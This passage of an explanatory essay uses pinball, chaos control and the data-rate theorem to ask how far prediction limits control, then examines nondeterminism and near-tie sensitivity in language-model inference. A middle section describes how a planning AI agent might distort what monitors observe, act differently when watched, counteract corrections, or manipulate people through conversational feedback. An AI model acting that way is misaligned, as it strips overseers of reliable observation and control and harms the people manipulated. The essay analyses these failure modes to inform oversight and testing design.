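With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the distance grows at least fivefold at every bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10^-10 m, reaches about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is larger than the disk's radius, so a ball that should have hit the centre of a disk may miss it.

The Lyapunov exponent, the measure used for the weather, is at least ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce. As with the weather, much greater precision adds relatively little to how far ahead anyone can predict. Somebody who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, adds fewer than nine more. Heninger argues that nobody can go much further, because at that scale Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

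He concludes that chaos limits skill, because a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that does consistently well. A superintelligence with better cameras and a better-machined ball might predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but it would reach the same limit soon afterwards.

Heninger also writes that professional players keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board. They catch it on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers.

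Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that this concession undoes the argument. The calculation describes a ball that nobody touches, and Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion about skill if it had given 120 bounces instead of 12. Branwen claimed that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue. Even if "days" is generous, the best players clearly score more than 12 bounces would allow. When another reader objected that professionals avoid the unstable process rather than control it, Branwen answered that control usually takes the form of such avoidance.

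Branwen is right about pinball, though Heninger's result still holds for the task he defined. If players can act on the ball only at launch, then however intelligent they are, they cannot reliably keep it among the disks for more than about 12 bounces. Real players can act again with the flippers. Catching the ball also removes error physically, because a ball that settles on a raised flipper ends up in nearly the same place however it came down. Digital circuits remove small errors in much the same way. After a catch, the next shot starts with only a small error, and the player has to predict only a second or two ahead.

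### Small nudges at the right moment

Control is possible inside the chaotic region too. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) starts from the fact that chaotic motion typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. A system exactly on one of these orbits would repeat it forever, but any small deviation grows, as with a pencil balanced on its point. Without intervention, the system eventually passes close to each of them.

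Their method is to choose one of these orbits, wait until the system comes near it, and then slightly change an adjustable setting so that the next step brings the system back towards the orbit. The controller then keeps measuring and making small changes.

The logistic map shows this with one variable. The rule is now

x → rx(1 − x)

with r = 3.9, which is still chaotic, and the controller can adjust r a little. The value 0.7436 is a fixed point, meaning that the rule turns it into itself. Close to it, each step multiplies a small deviation by about −1.9, so the value jumps to the other side and lands nearly twice as far away. Suppose x is 0.004 too high. If the controller does nothing, the next deviation is about −0.0077. If the controller raises r by 0.04, to 3.94, for that one step, it is about −0.0001. The general rule is to change r by ten times the measured deviation:

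| Step | Deviation with r left at 3.9 | Deviation with r adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 1 | −0.0077 | −0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0143 | 0.0000 |
| 3 | −0.0280 | 0.0000 |
| 5 | −0.1052 | 0.0000 |
| 7 | −0.3935 | 0.0000 |

The right-hand column assumes perfect measurements, but the method also works with imperfect ones. If each reading of x can be off by up to 0.001, the same rule keeps x within about 0.002 of the fixed point for as long as measurement continues. A forecast from a single such reading is useless after about nine steps.

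The controller has to wait until x is close to the target. If r may change by no more than 0.04, the rule works only when x is within 0.004 of the target, and x typically takes something like a hundred steps or more to get there on its own. Ott and colleagues found that the average wait grows as a power law as the permitted nudge shrinks. They also tested the method by simulating a two-variable map with random noise. The system stayed near the target most of the time, but the noise occasionally threw it out, and it then wandered chaotically until the controller caught it again.

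The controller doesn't need the system's equations either, because it can estimate everything the method uses from past measurements. Chaos can even help, because a chaotic system has many possible orbits and small nudges are enough to switch between them. Similar nudges would only slightly change a system that settles into one regular cycle. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to hold a physical system near each of two orbits and switch between them at will.

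The original method does not apply directly to systems without friction. *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* explains why and extends the method to cover them. In a simulation described in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, a frictionless ball bounces for ever inside a closed, slightly misshapen wall, and a controller makes small changes to the wall's shape. The controller held the ball on unstable paths of four, five and nine bounces for 5,000 circuits each, which for the nine-bounce path is 45,000 bounces in a row. Real pinball tables don't have walls that change shape between bounces, and a simulated controller gets unusually clean measurements. But the difference between 12 and 45,000 bounces comes from acting repeatedly, since the controller could not have forecast the untouched ball nearly that far.

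### How much the controller has to measure

For linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed multiple of the present one plus the effect of the input, control theorists know exactly how much information a controller needs. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the result, known as the data-rate theorem, in a form they credit to Girish Nair and Robin Evans. To stabilise an unstable linear system, feedback must carry R bits per step, where

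R > Σ log2 |λ(i)|

Each λ(i) is the factor by which errors grow per step in one direction, and the sum covers only the directions in which errors do not shrink. Every controller fails below the required rate, and some controller succeeds at any rate above it, provided that the inputs can move the system in those directions.

With a growth factor of 5, as in Heninger's pinball, the threshold is log2 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce. Suppose the controller knows the ball's position to within a range of 1 mm. One bounce later, the range is 5 mm. A sensor that reports which quarter of this range contains the ball supplies 2 bits and narrows the range to 1.25 mm, which is wider than before the bounce. After ten bounces, the range exceeds 9 mm. A sensor that reports which eighth contains the ball supplies 3 bits and narrows the range to 0.625 mm. After ten bounces, the range is about 0.01 mm.

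Heninger's 12 bounces follow from the same arithmetic. Knowing a position to within an atom's width, on a scale of 2 cm, takes about 28 bits. Each bounce uses up 2.3 bits, so the bits run out after 12 bounces. A controller that measures the ball at every bounce can use far cruder measurements, because each measurement replaces the bits used up by the last bounce.

Real systems are also subject to random disturbances, so a rate just above the threshold gives only loose control. Gupta and Murray's *Lecture Summary* gives a formula for how far the state must sometimes stray. If each bounce also knocks the ball by up to 1 mm either way, the worst-case deviation is at least 2.7 mm with 3 bits per bounce and at least 1.5 mm with 4 bits.

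Control depends on how reliably measurements arrive as well as on how precise they are. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) studies links whose capacity varies at random. If a link either delivers a perfect measurement or loses it, and the growth factor is 5, each lost measurement multiplies the squared error by 25. If more than one measurement in 25 is lost at random, rare long runs of losses produce such large errors that the average squared error grows without limit, even though the measurements that arrive are perfect.

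The theorem originally concerned a controller that receives perfect measurements over a link with limited capacity. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines limits in the sensor instead. It shows that if the observations contain too little information about the growing errors, no controller can keep the system bounded, however the observations are processed. The minimum rate of information is again the rate at which the errors grow. Meeting that minimum is not always enough, because some kinds of sensor leave uncertainty with a shape that takes extra information to remove.

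For pinball, 2.3 bits is only an approximation, because bouncing off a curved surface is not a linear process and the factor of 5 is a minimum that glancing hits exceed. Nair, Evans and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for nonlinear systems in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, but it applies to holding a system at a chosen point and uses the growth factors there. For linear systems, one theorem covers holding a system near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from anywhere, but *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that these are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems.

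### Two slogans about prediction

In arguments about chaos and AI, some people say that nobody can control what they cannot predict. Others, including a reviewer of Heninger's essay, say that how hard something is to predict has nothing to do with how hard it is to control.

Control requires some prediction, but the forecast need not reach as far ahead as the control does. The controller of the logistic map can hold x near the fixed point indefinitely by predicting only one step ahead. The prediction must correctly show that raising r raises the next value, and by roughly how much. A controller that lowered r when it should have raised it would nearly quadruple the deviation at each step, which is worse than leaving the map alone.

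Prediction and control are still related, because the growth factor of 5 determines both how soon a forecast of the ball becomes useless and how much a controller must measure. Li and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, keeping an estimate of the state accurate requires the same minimum rate of information as keeping the state itself under control. Sensors that are too poor to track an unstable system therefore can't be used to stabilise it.

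Being able to track a system is not enough to control it. Weather services track the atmosphere very well but can do almost nothing to change it. A pinball player can forecast only a few bounces, yet can keep the ball in play for a long time by using the flippers to redirect it.

Another way to control a system, which requires no measurement, is to alter it so that errors stop growing. Branwen's example is Kapitza's pendulum, a rigid pendulum that will stand upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough. This is consistent with the data-rate theorem because the vibration makes the upside-down position stable, and the theorem requires no information to keep a stable system where it is.

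### What feedback control needs

These cases suggest four requirements for steering an unstable system by feedback:

- The measurements must reveal the errors that grow, and must supply information about them faster than the growth destroys it.
- The controller needs a short-range model of what the system will do next and of how an input will change that.
- The controller must be fast enough to measure, decide and act before the error becomes too large to correct.
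- The inputs must be strong enough to push the system back.

Speed, prediction and precision can partly make up for one another. Branwen points to fusion reactors, where the plasma would escape within milliseconds but fast, fairly unintelligent control systems hold it in place. Prediction can also make up for a lack of speed. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with systems that move as fast as the controller can measure and respond, or faster. Its controller works out each nudge one or more cycles before it is due, which requires more precise measurement. In pinball, every bounce of delay multiplies the error in the last measurement by at least 5, so a controller that is two bounces late needs a sensor at least 25 times as precise.

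An agent that plans, meaning one that chooses actions by working out their consequences for some goal, might react to being watched, learn from earlier corrections and resist control. A pinball does none of these things, so each of the four requirements could fail for such an agent in ways it cannot in pinball.

Measurements are less trustworthy if the controller learns about the agent mainly from the agent's reports, or from its behavior when it can tell that someone is watching. The agent's choices then affect what the observations contain, and a better controller cannot recover information they leave out.

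The short-range model may also stop working. Changing r by ten times the deviation succeeds because the map responds to the thousandth correction just as it did to the first. An agent that has worked out the controller's rule may start to respond differently. Control can also be too slow, because, as Wiener warned in 1960, the machine may act before people have understood what it is doing. Alsing and colleagues' remedy is to work further ahead, but this relies more heavily on the model when its accuracy is in doubt.

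The largest difference may be how strong the controller's inputs must be. A change of 0.04 in r is enough because the map is already close to the fixed point and nothing in it resists the correction. An agent pursuing a goal may steer back if the controller's nudge takes it away from that goal. The controller then needs inputs that the agent cannot counteract, such as a power supply the agent cannot reach.

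An agent can also be far easier to control than a ball, because people can tell it what they want. If it is trying to do what they want, it will correct many of the errors that the controller would otherwise have to correct. Whether an agent's planning helps or hinders the controller therefore depends on the agent's goal, which can't be inferred from the growth of small errors or the data-rate theorem.

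Researchers have begun to apply the theorem to AI agents. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) uses it to motivate relating information to stability when agents interact, but cautions that for nonlinear systems the corresponding formula does not automatically give a threshold. It also notes that a system can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault. Being able to predict an agent's behavior accurately is therefore poor evidence that anyone can change that behavior.

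### Could an AI steer a chaotic world?

The same four requirements apply when the AI is the controller and the world is the system. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos will limit even an AI with unbounded intelligence. Even much better measurements extend a forecast only a little, so intelligence brings diminishing returns. They accept that an AI could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems and might find patterns that people have missed.

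AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a story sometimes told about superintelligence. An AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends in factories able to kill everyone. The page calls such a plan ridiculous because the chain would pass through something chaotic at some point. This seems right, since the plan is like a pinball launch, with one precise action at the start and no corrections afterwards.

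Most plans can be adjusted along the way. A general or a company director makes a move, sees what happens and makes another. AI Impacts gives the similar example of the weather, which people can partly influence by seeding clouds if they adjust what they do every day. An AI that could observe and respond to the results of its actions would only need to forecast as far ahead as its next correction.

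Chaos in the brain raises the same issue. AI Impacts reports that errors in a model of chaotic neurons typically grow substantially in less than a second. Even a very accurate copy of somebody's brain would then soon stop matching the original, so an AI could not find the perfect manipulative sentence by trying thousands of them on the copy. But it could still manipulate people the way human con artists do, by watching how the victim reacts and changing its story, because in a long conversation it gets feedback every few seconds.

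Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly argue that intelligence gives a smaller advantage in long-term goals, where everyone must rely on rules of thumb, than in short-term ones that allow detailed prediction. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts accepts that the benefit of extra intelligence may decline in chaotic settings, but doubts their conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult, and many of the things people do badly are not chaotic.

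Critics add that if the world's unpredictability prevented an AI from carrying out long plans, it would also prevent people from doing so, yet people build railways and run vaccination campaigns. Nobody has shown that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth finding, which would have to be true for an AI to do little better. An AI competing with people would also only need to predict and steer better than they do, which may be far easier than reaching the physical limit.

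Chaos can even help a controller, because it amplifies small pushes. *The control of chaos*, a review of the field, describes targeting, a technique that uses this amplification to bring a chaotic system to a chosen state. Near the fixed point of the logistic map, a push of 0.001 can change the value by about 0.3 within nine steps. But errors in the controller's knowledge of the state grow as fast as the effect of the push. To aim the push, the controller has to know the current value to much better than 0.001, and it can't aim further ahead than it can forecast.

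*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) restates the limited range of forecasts as a constraint on any agent that runs an algorithm, without claiming a new bound. Such limits are real, but it is less clear how much they restrict an AI in practice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that theoretical limits on superintelligence may be "somewhat vacuous in practice", because approximations and rules of thumb often work very well. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says an AI is unlikely to break limits such as the unpredictability of chaotic systems, and more likely to find ways around the assumptions behind them.

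Heninger's pinball calculation depends on many assumptions of that kind. Branwen suggested getting around them by steering a magnetic ball from outside the machine, opening the back and switching on operator mode, or gluing a false number over the score display. The calculation would still be correct for a ball that nobody interferes with, but it would no longer limit the score. Restricting what an AI can observe and which inputs it can reach is therefore a better way to limit what it can do to the world than relying on chaos to defeat its plans.

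## The same prompt, many runs: repeatability and sensitivity in language models

Because a language model's prompt and weights are stored as digits, someone can run it twice with exactly the same input, whereas a pinball player can never launch the ball in exactly the same way twice. Greedy decoding also removes the random draw, so the model should produce the same text every time.

In practice, language models often give different replies to the same prompt, even with greedy decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, using greedy decoding and replies of 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

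All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, just after Feynman's date of birth, 992 replies gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Someone who had seen one reply could have predicted the first 102 tokens of any other, but even the best single guess at the full text would have been wrong more than nine times in ten.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

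Computers keep a limited number of digits for most numbers and round off the rest, so the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Engineers at Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

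A language model computes its scores from many such sums, usually with only 16 bits per number. People often attribute the variation to graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has many cores running in parallel, and if it added their results in whatever order they finished, the rounding would change from run to run.

Some GPU programs add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, but the ones that compute a language model's replies normally don't. When engineers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Rounding explains why a different order gives a different answer, but something else has to change the order.

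### Other people's requests as a hidden input

Thinking Machines traces the change to the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. With a large batch, the software can give each core its own requests, and the core adds up each sum from beginning to end. With a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the subtotals. Splitting the sums changes the order in which the numbers are added.

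The batch size depends on how many requests other people are sending to the server. Their traffic therefore changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the scores. Usually the top token is far enough ahead that it is still chosen. If two tokens are almost tied, the second may be chosen instead, and the rest of the text can then differ too.

Other users' requests affect the reply only through the size of the batch, not through their content. The same problem occurs on processors other than GPUs.

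The server as a whole is deterministic, because exactly the same set of requests always gives the same replies. In the notation x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), the input u includes both the prompt, which the user chooses, and the load on the server, which the user can neither see nor control. The operator could in principle record every batch and run it again.

Thinking Machines instead removed the dependence by rewriting the routines so that the order of additions for each request is the same at any batch size. The hardest part was attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens by summing it. The usual software divides this sum into however many equal parts will keep the cores busy. The new version fixes the size of the parts, so a sum over 1,000 entries always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

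The repair makes the server slower. The engineers timed it on one GPU with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first repaired version took 55 seconds, and a better attention routine reduced this to 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. They had made little effort to optimise the repaired version, so the slowdown may shrink.

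The repaired server's reply is no more accurate than the others, because the engineers chose one order of addition among many equally good ones. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace were correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

### Different machines and number formats

Fixing the batch size is not enough to make replies match on different hardware. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at once, and three batch sizes. They repeated this with three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 uses fewer of them for precision and more for range. FP32 uses 32 bits and is about 65,000 times more precise than BF16.

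These are the results for two of the models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics. The figures are standard deviations across the 12 set-ups:

| Model | Format | Accuracy (percentage points) | Length of answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| | FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BF16 | 1.71 | 211 |
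| | FP16 | 0 | 48 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. It could use up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other model, so it had many more chances to reach a near tie between the two most likely next tokens. Yuan and colleagues also found that the probabilities of these two tokens were often very close in reasoning models. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% on another.

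With only 30 problems, a standard deviation of 9 percentage points is nearly three problems, enough to reverse the ranking of two models tested once each. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point in BF16. Even in FP32, the length of the answers on this set still varied by 139 tokens.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to the order in which parallel threads finish, and Thinking Machines quoted that passage as an example of the explanation they were correcting. The measurements don't depend on that explanation, because the order of addition can differ between the 12 set-ups whether or not any one of them varies from run to run.

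Changing only the number format has a similar effect. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, made each model exactly repeatable within BF16 and within FP16, on the same hardware, and then compared the two formats. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts, depending on the model and the benchmark. This matters because a company may serve the same model in BF16 on some machines and FP16 on others, sometimes only because the software defaults differ.

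They also checked whether the replies diverged because some prompts caused larger errors inside the model. Errors built up through the layers in much the same way whether or not the token changed, but the gap between the two highest scores differed. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts gave different texts. The median gap at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases BF16 had rounded the two scores to the same number. For the prompts that gave matching texts, the median gap at comparable points was about 5.9.

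This suggests a repair that needs less computation. The model computes normally and redoes only the final calculation in FP32 when the two leading scores are within 0.001 of each other. That happened on about 1% of steps. On one type of GPU, the repair raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points and slowed the model by less than 4%. Redoing some of the earlier layers in FP32 as well reduced agreement from 63% to 44%. Redoing only the final calculation stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more, so it would be of little use on a busy server.

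### Different words, same result

Two texts can be worded differently without differing in any way that matters to the user. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B, which solves about half of a standard set of programming problems, write its programs in both formats. The texts were identical for only 26.2% of the problems, but running the programs gave the same outcome for 97.6%.

The same model was less consistent on grade-school mathematics, where its final answer was right in one format and wrong in the other for 19% of the prompts. Such changes can go in both directions and largely cancel out, so a model tested twice may get almost the same average score even though its results differ on many individual problems.

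Whether rounding makes a model unpredictable depends on what you want to predict. Rounding makes this model's exact text very hard to predict, but hardly affects predictions of whether its program will pass the tests. The overall score on a large benchmark is even easier to predict.

### How a disturbance grows inside the model

Near ties explain which token changes, but a rounding error has to pass through the model's layers before it can affect the scores. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues studied this in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026). A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers changed these numbers by tiny amounts and recorded the model's final internal state, from which it computes the scores. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mainly in FP32.

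They describe three regimes, depending on the size of the change:

- Below a threshold of roughly 10^-10, rounding removes the change completely and the final state stays the same to the last bit.
- Above it, rounding errors dominate, and the final state jumps by an amount that hardly depends on the direction of the change.
- With much larger changes, such as 0.1, the output follows the model's real sensitivity, which is high in some directions and low in others.

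Researchers measured instability by increasing the change in very small steps and dividing each movement of the final state by the step size. The median result was exactly zero because most steps had no effect. The mean was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million because the state jumped on a few steps.

The ratios reach the millions largely because the change in output is divided by a tiny step, as Islam and colleagues themselves point out. If a step of 10^-10 moves the output by 0.0001, the ratio is a million, although the output has hardly moved. Over a whole series of steps, the final state moved by at most 0.015 in any of their four combinations of model and prompts. In three of the four, the top token's lead stayed the same to four decimal places, so these disturbances were far too small to change the next word.

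In another experiment, the researchers altered the embedding of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens were almost exactly tied. They then tested a grid of points around that position, spaced 10^-10 apart. Between 15% and 16% of neighbouring points had different leading tokens, and the map of leading tokens broke up into about 800 patches. Even someone who knew the results at the adjacent points would have to run the calculation to be sure of the leading token at a given point.

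But the researchers had to construct the tie. Normally the top token for that prompt has a clear lead, and a map of the same size would presumably have shown one winner everywhere. The experiment shows how irregular a decision is once two tokens are almost tied, but not how often such near-ties occur. The figures from Du and colleagues are more useful for estimating that. If the two leading scores are within 0.001 of each other on about 1% of steps, a text of 1,000 tokens contains about ten near-ties. If either token could win each of the ten, 1,024 texts would already be possible, so 80 versions of the Feynman reply are not surprising.

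Islam and colleagues also suggest that numerical instability explains a large share of the failures in systems where several AI agents work together. They did not test any such system, and agents can fail to agree for many other reasons.

Their last experiment gives a better estimate of the model's sensitivity apart from rounding error. They added a little random noise to the input, ran the model many times and averaged the results, which largely cancelled the rounding errors. The estimated sensitivity in the most sensitive direction fell from over 900 to about 600, close to the 615 they had calculated from the model's derivatives.

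### Which exponents have been measured

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) separates three processes that people often confuse when they call language models chaotic. A disturbance can grow from layer to layer while the model computes one token, from token to token while it writes, or from step to step while it is being trained. A 600-fold stretch of a disturbance looks much more chaotic if the model applies it repeatedly than if it happens once. Each process could have its own Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate.

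Farid measured the exponent across layers in two small models from the Pythia family. It was between 1.1 and 1.2 per layer in the 6-layer model and 0.58 in the 12-layer model. In both, a disturbance in the most sensitive direction grows about a thousandfold between the first layer and the last. Training had made the individual layers much more sensitive, but growth across the whole stack rose far less, because the direction that one layer stretches most is usually not the one that the next layer stretches most.

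Farid writes that, for tokens, the exponent "has not been measured for language models". His summary table lists the divergence of nearby texts as measured, but divergence alone does not give a rate. He also cites Jones, who found positive exponents in a modified system that feeds back an average over possible tokens instead of choosing one. This change removes the step that makes ordinary text generation discrete.

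Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, came closest to measuring this sensitivity. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer a prompt twice with greedy decoding, once from the prompt's original embedding and once from a slightly disturbed one. If the model were chaotic in the way Lorenz's equations are, the internal states of the two runs should have moved apart exponentially from the start.

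In about 90% of pairs, however, both runs produced the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one run produced a different token, and the distance quickly grew to its limit. Exponential curves generally fitted this pattern poorly, and Jaca and colleagues concluded that they could not give a robust overall exponent. They used the number of tokens before the first difference instead.

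They also tested how the disturbance persists while the two texts are still identical, by limiting how many earlier tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With a very short window, they diverged almost at once. With a medium window, they never diverged, because the disturbed prompt fell outside it after enough identical tokens had followed. With a long window, they diverged again, after a delay. The disturbance therefore travels through attention to earlier tokens, whose stored numbers still differ slightly between the two runs.

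### Is this chaos?

Jaca and colleagues argue that a language model is chaotic, or nearly so. Its internal states stay within bounds, small disturbances can lead to completely different texts, and plots of when it returns to similar states look rather like those of Lorenz's system. These results come from one small model, although the researchers repeated their analysis of the layers on a second.

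The case for calling language models chaotic, in the sense used for the weather, is weak. Chaos is a long-run property, but a model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, each with different weights, so no operation repeats for long enough. The definition also assumes that differences can be arbitrarily small, but in a model, differences below the rounding threshold vanish, and two output tokens are either the same or different.

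Choosing a token also removes small errors, much as a circuit restores 4.7 volts to 5. Whether "Paris" leads by 5.90 or 5.91, the next step receives the same word. The correction is incomplete, because the model keeps the slightly different numbers it computed for earlier words, but it explains why two runs can agree for hundreds of tokens. When two tokens are almost tied, however, a tiny error can change which one is chosen. After that, the runs have different inputs, and more precise arithmetic will not make their texts match again.

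The value of precision differs between the two pictures. In a chaotic system, each tenfold reduction in error extends the forecast by the same amount of time. If instead texts diverge only at near ties, errors don't build up while the words agree, and one token in 1,000 is close enough to a tie to flip, the texts will agree for about 1,000 tokens on average. Errors ten times smaller would leave about one such token in 10,000, so the texts would agree for ten times as long.

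The experiments of Yuan and colleagues fit the second picture better. FP32 has 16 more bits of precision than BF16. If errors doubled with every token, the extra bits would delay divergence by 16 tokens, and if they doubled every hundred tokens, by 1,600. But with FP32, the length of every answer to the competition problems stayed the same across all 12 set-ups for all four models, though the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens. This does not rule out slow growth, which could be tested directly by measuring when the texts diverge at several levels of precision.

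Greedy decoding can also make a model's output easy to predict, because the text gets stuck in a loop. Farid gave GPT-2 and Pythia-160M 40 prompts each and let them write 320 tokens per prompt. In each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended up repeating the same passage, typically about 22 tokens long. Once a text is in such a loop, anyone can predict the rest of it. These are small, old models. A newer reasoning model he tested did not loop exactly, but at low temperature it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it ran out of tokens.

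"Sensitive near ties" is therefore a more accurate description than "chaotic", at least for the models that people have measured. When someone needs the exact text, engineers can largely solve the problem by using higher numerical precision or a fixed order of addition, whereas weather forecasters have no comparable fix.

### Small changes to the prompt

Neither repair reduces a model's sensitivity to how the user words a request. Changing one word of a prompt is a far larger change than a rounding error. In the scheme of Islam and colleagues, it belongs to the regime where the model's real sensitivity determines the output, so a perfectly repeatable server will respond to the new wording just as strongly as any other, and in the same way each time.

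Islam and colleagues cite two results on sensitivity. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 13.78% of a model's correct answers became wrong after the researchers gave it a persona. In another, by Vijayaraj, changes of about a thousandth in the embedding altered the predicted diagnosis in 12.4% of clinical cases. A persona is a meaningful instruction, so the first result isn't really evidence of sensitivity to trivial changes. The second comes closer, although users can't make such a small change to an embedding by typing.

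A useful model has to be sensitive to some small changes in its prompt. "Delete the files I marked" and "Delete the files I didn't mark" differ by very little and should have opposite results. Most people control a model mainly through its prompt, and this sensitivity is what lets them do so. But if the model also reacts to differences that shouldn't matter, such as a polite opening or the order of two examples, people can't be sure what effect their instructions will have.

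Running the same prompt again will not reveal whether a model is sensitive to wording. A tester has to write many versions of the request that mean the same thing and see how often the result changes. This measures sensitivity only for the versions tested, and users will always find other ways to phrase the request.

### What repeatability is good for

Suppose an AI agent has deleted a customer's database and the company wants to know why. The log shows what the agent wrote. If the company can also reproduce the run exactly, its engineers can examine the model's internal state at each step and change one thing at a time. If they remove a sentence from the prompt and the agent no longer deletes anything, they know the sentence made the difference in that run. Without repeatability, the different outcome might be due to server load, and they would need many runs with and without the sentence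 to find out.

To replay a run exactly, a company needs a record of the prompt, the weights, the seed, the number format, the software version, the type of hardware, and every web page or other result that the agent received from outside. Du and colleagues warn that an auditor who runs the model in a different format may not get the logged text, even if both machines are perfectly repeatable. A company therefore can't rely on a slower, repaired version of its software to investigate what the fast version did for customers, because the two may produce different text.

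The auditor can partly get around this by feeding the logged text back into the model, token by token, and checking the score each token had. If the agent's decisive word was almost tied with a harmless one, the auditor will see the near-tie, even though the auditor's machine would have chosen the harmless word.

Repeatability can also help a developer control training. In reinforcement learning, one program has the model write answers and another works out how to adjust the weights. If the two programs round numbers differently, the second adjusts a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the model's performance collapsed partway through training unless the engineers corrected for this difference. When they made the two programs' results identical to the last bit, training went smoothly without the correction.

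None of this lets us predict how a model will reply to a new prompt. Turing's Manchester program was perfectly repeatable too. We learn no more about the reply to the next prompt from a thousand identical replies about Feynman than from one.

### What a single run hides

A single repeatable run can make a model look more predictable than it is, because greedy decoding shows the tester only one of the texts the model could produce. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, greedy decoding always produces "yes", and the tester may conclude that the model is certain. Most chatbots don't use greedy decoding, so about half of their users would get "no".

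This matters most for rare, harmful behavior. Suppose that, at the settings customers use, a model responds dangerously to a certain request once in 1,000 times. A greedy test will probably never show it, however often the tester repeats it. With random sampling, the chance of missing it in n runs is

(1 − 0.001)^n

which is about 37% for 1,000 runs and 5% for 3,000. If a million customers make that request, about a thousand of them will get the dangerous response.

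For similar reasons, Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers with enough computing resources use random sampling, run each test several times and report the average with error bars. They recommend FP32 for researchers who can make only one greedy run.

The objection is to relying on a single run, not to repeatable software itself. A tester can leave sampling switched on and run the repaired server with 3,000 different seeds to see the range of the model's behavior. Engineers can then reproduce any dangerous response from its seed. On an ordinary server, they might see the response once and never manage to reproduce it.

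One run is sometimes enough to calculate the odds, if the software saves the scores of all the possible next tokens and not just the winning token. Farid did this for the loops in GPT-2 and Pythia. As long as a text stays in its loop, the next words are known, so he could use the scores from one greedy run to calculate the chance of leaving the loop at any temperature. For GPT-2, the chance that a text would still be in its loop at the end was typically 89% at a temperature of 0.31 and 6% at 0.75. He checked the method by sampling texts at random, and every result was within the expected statistical error.

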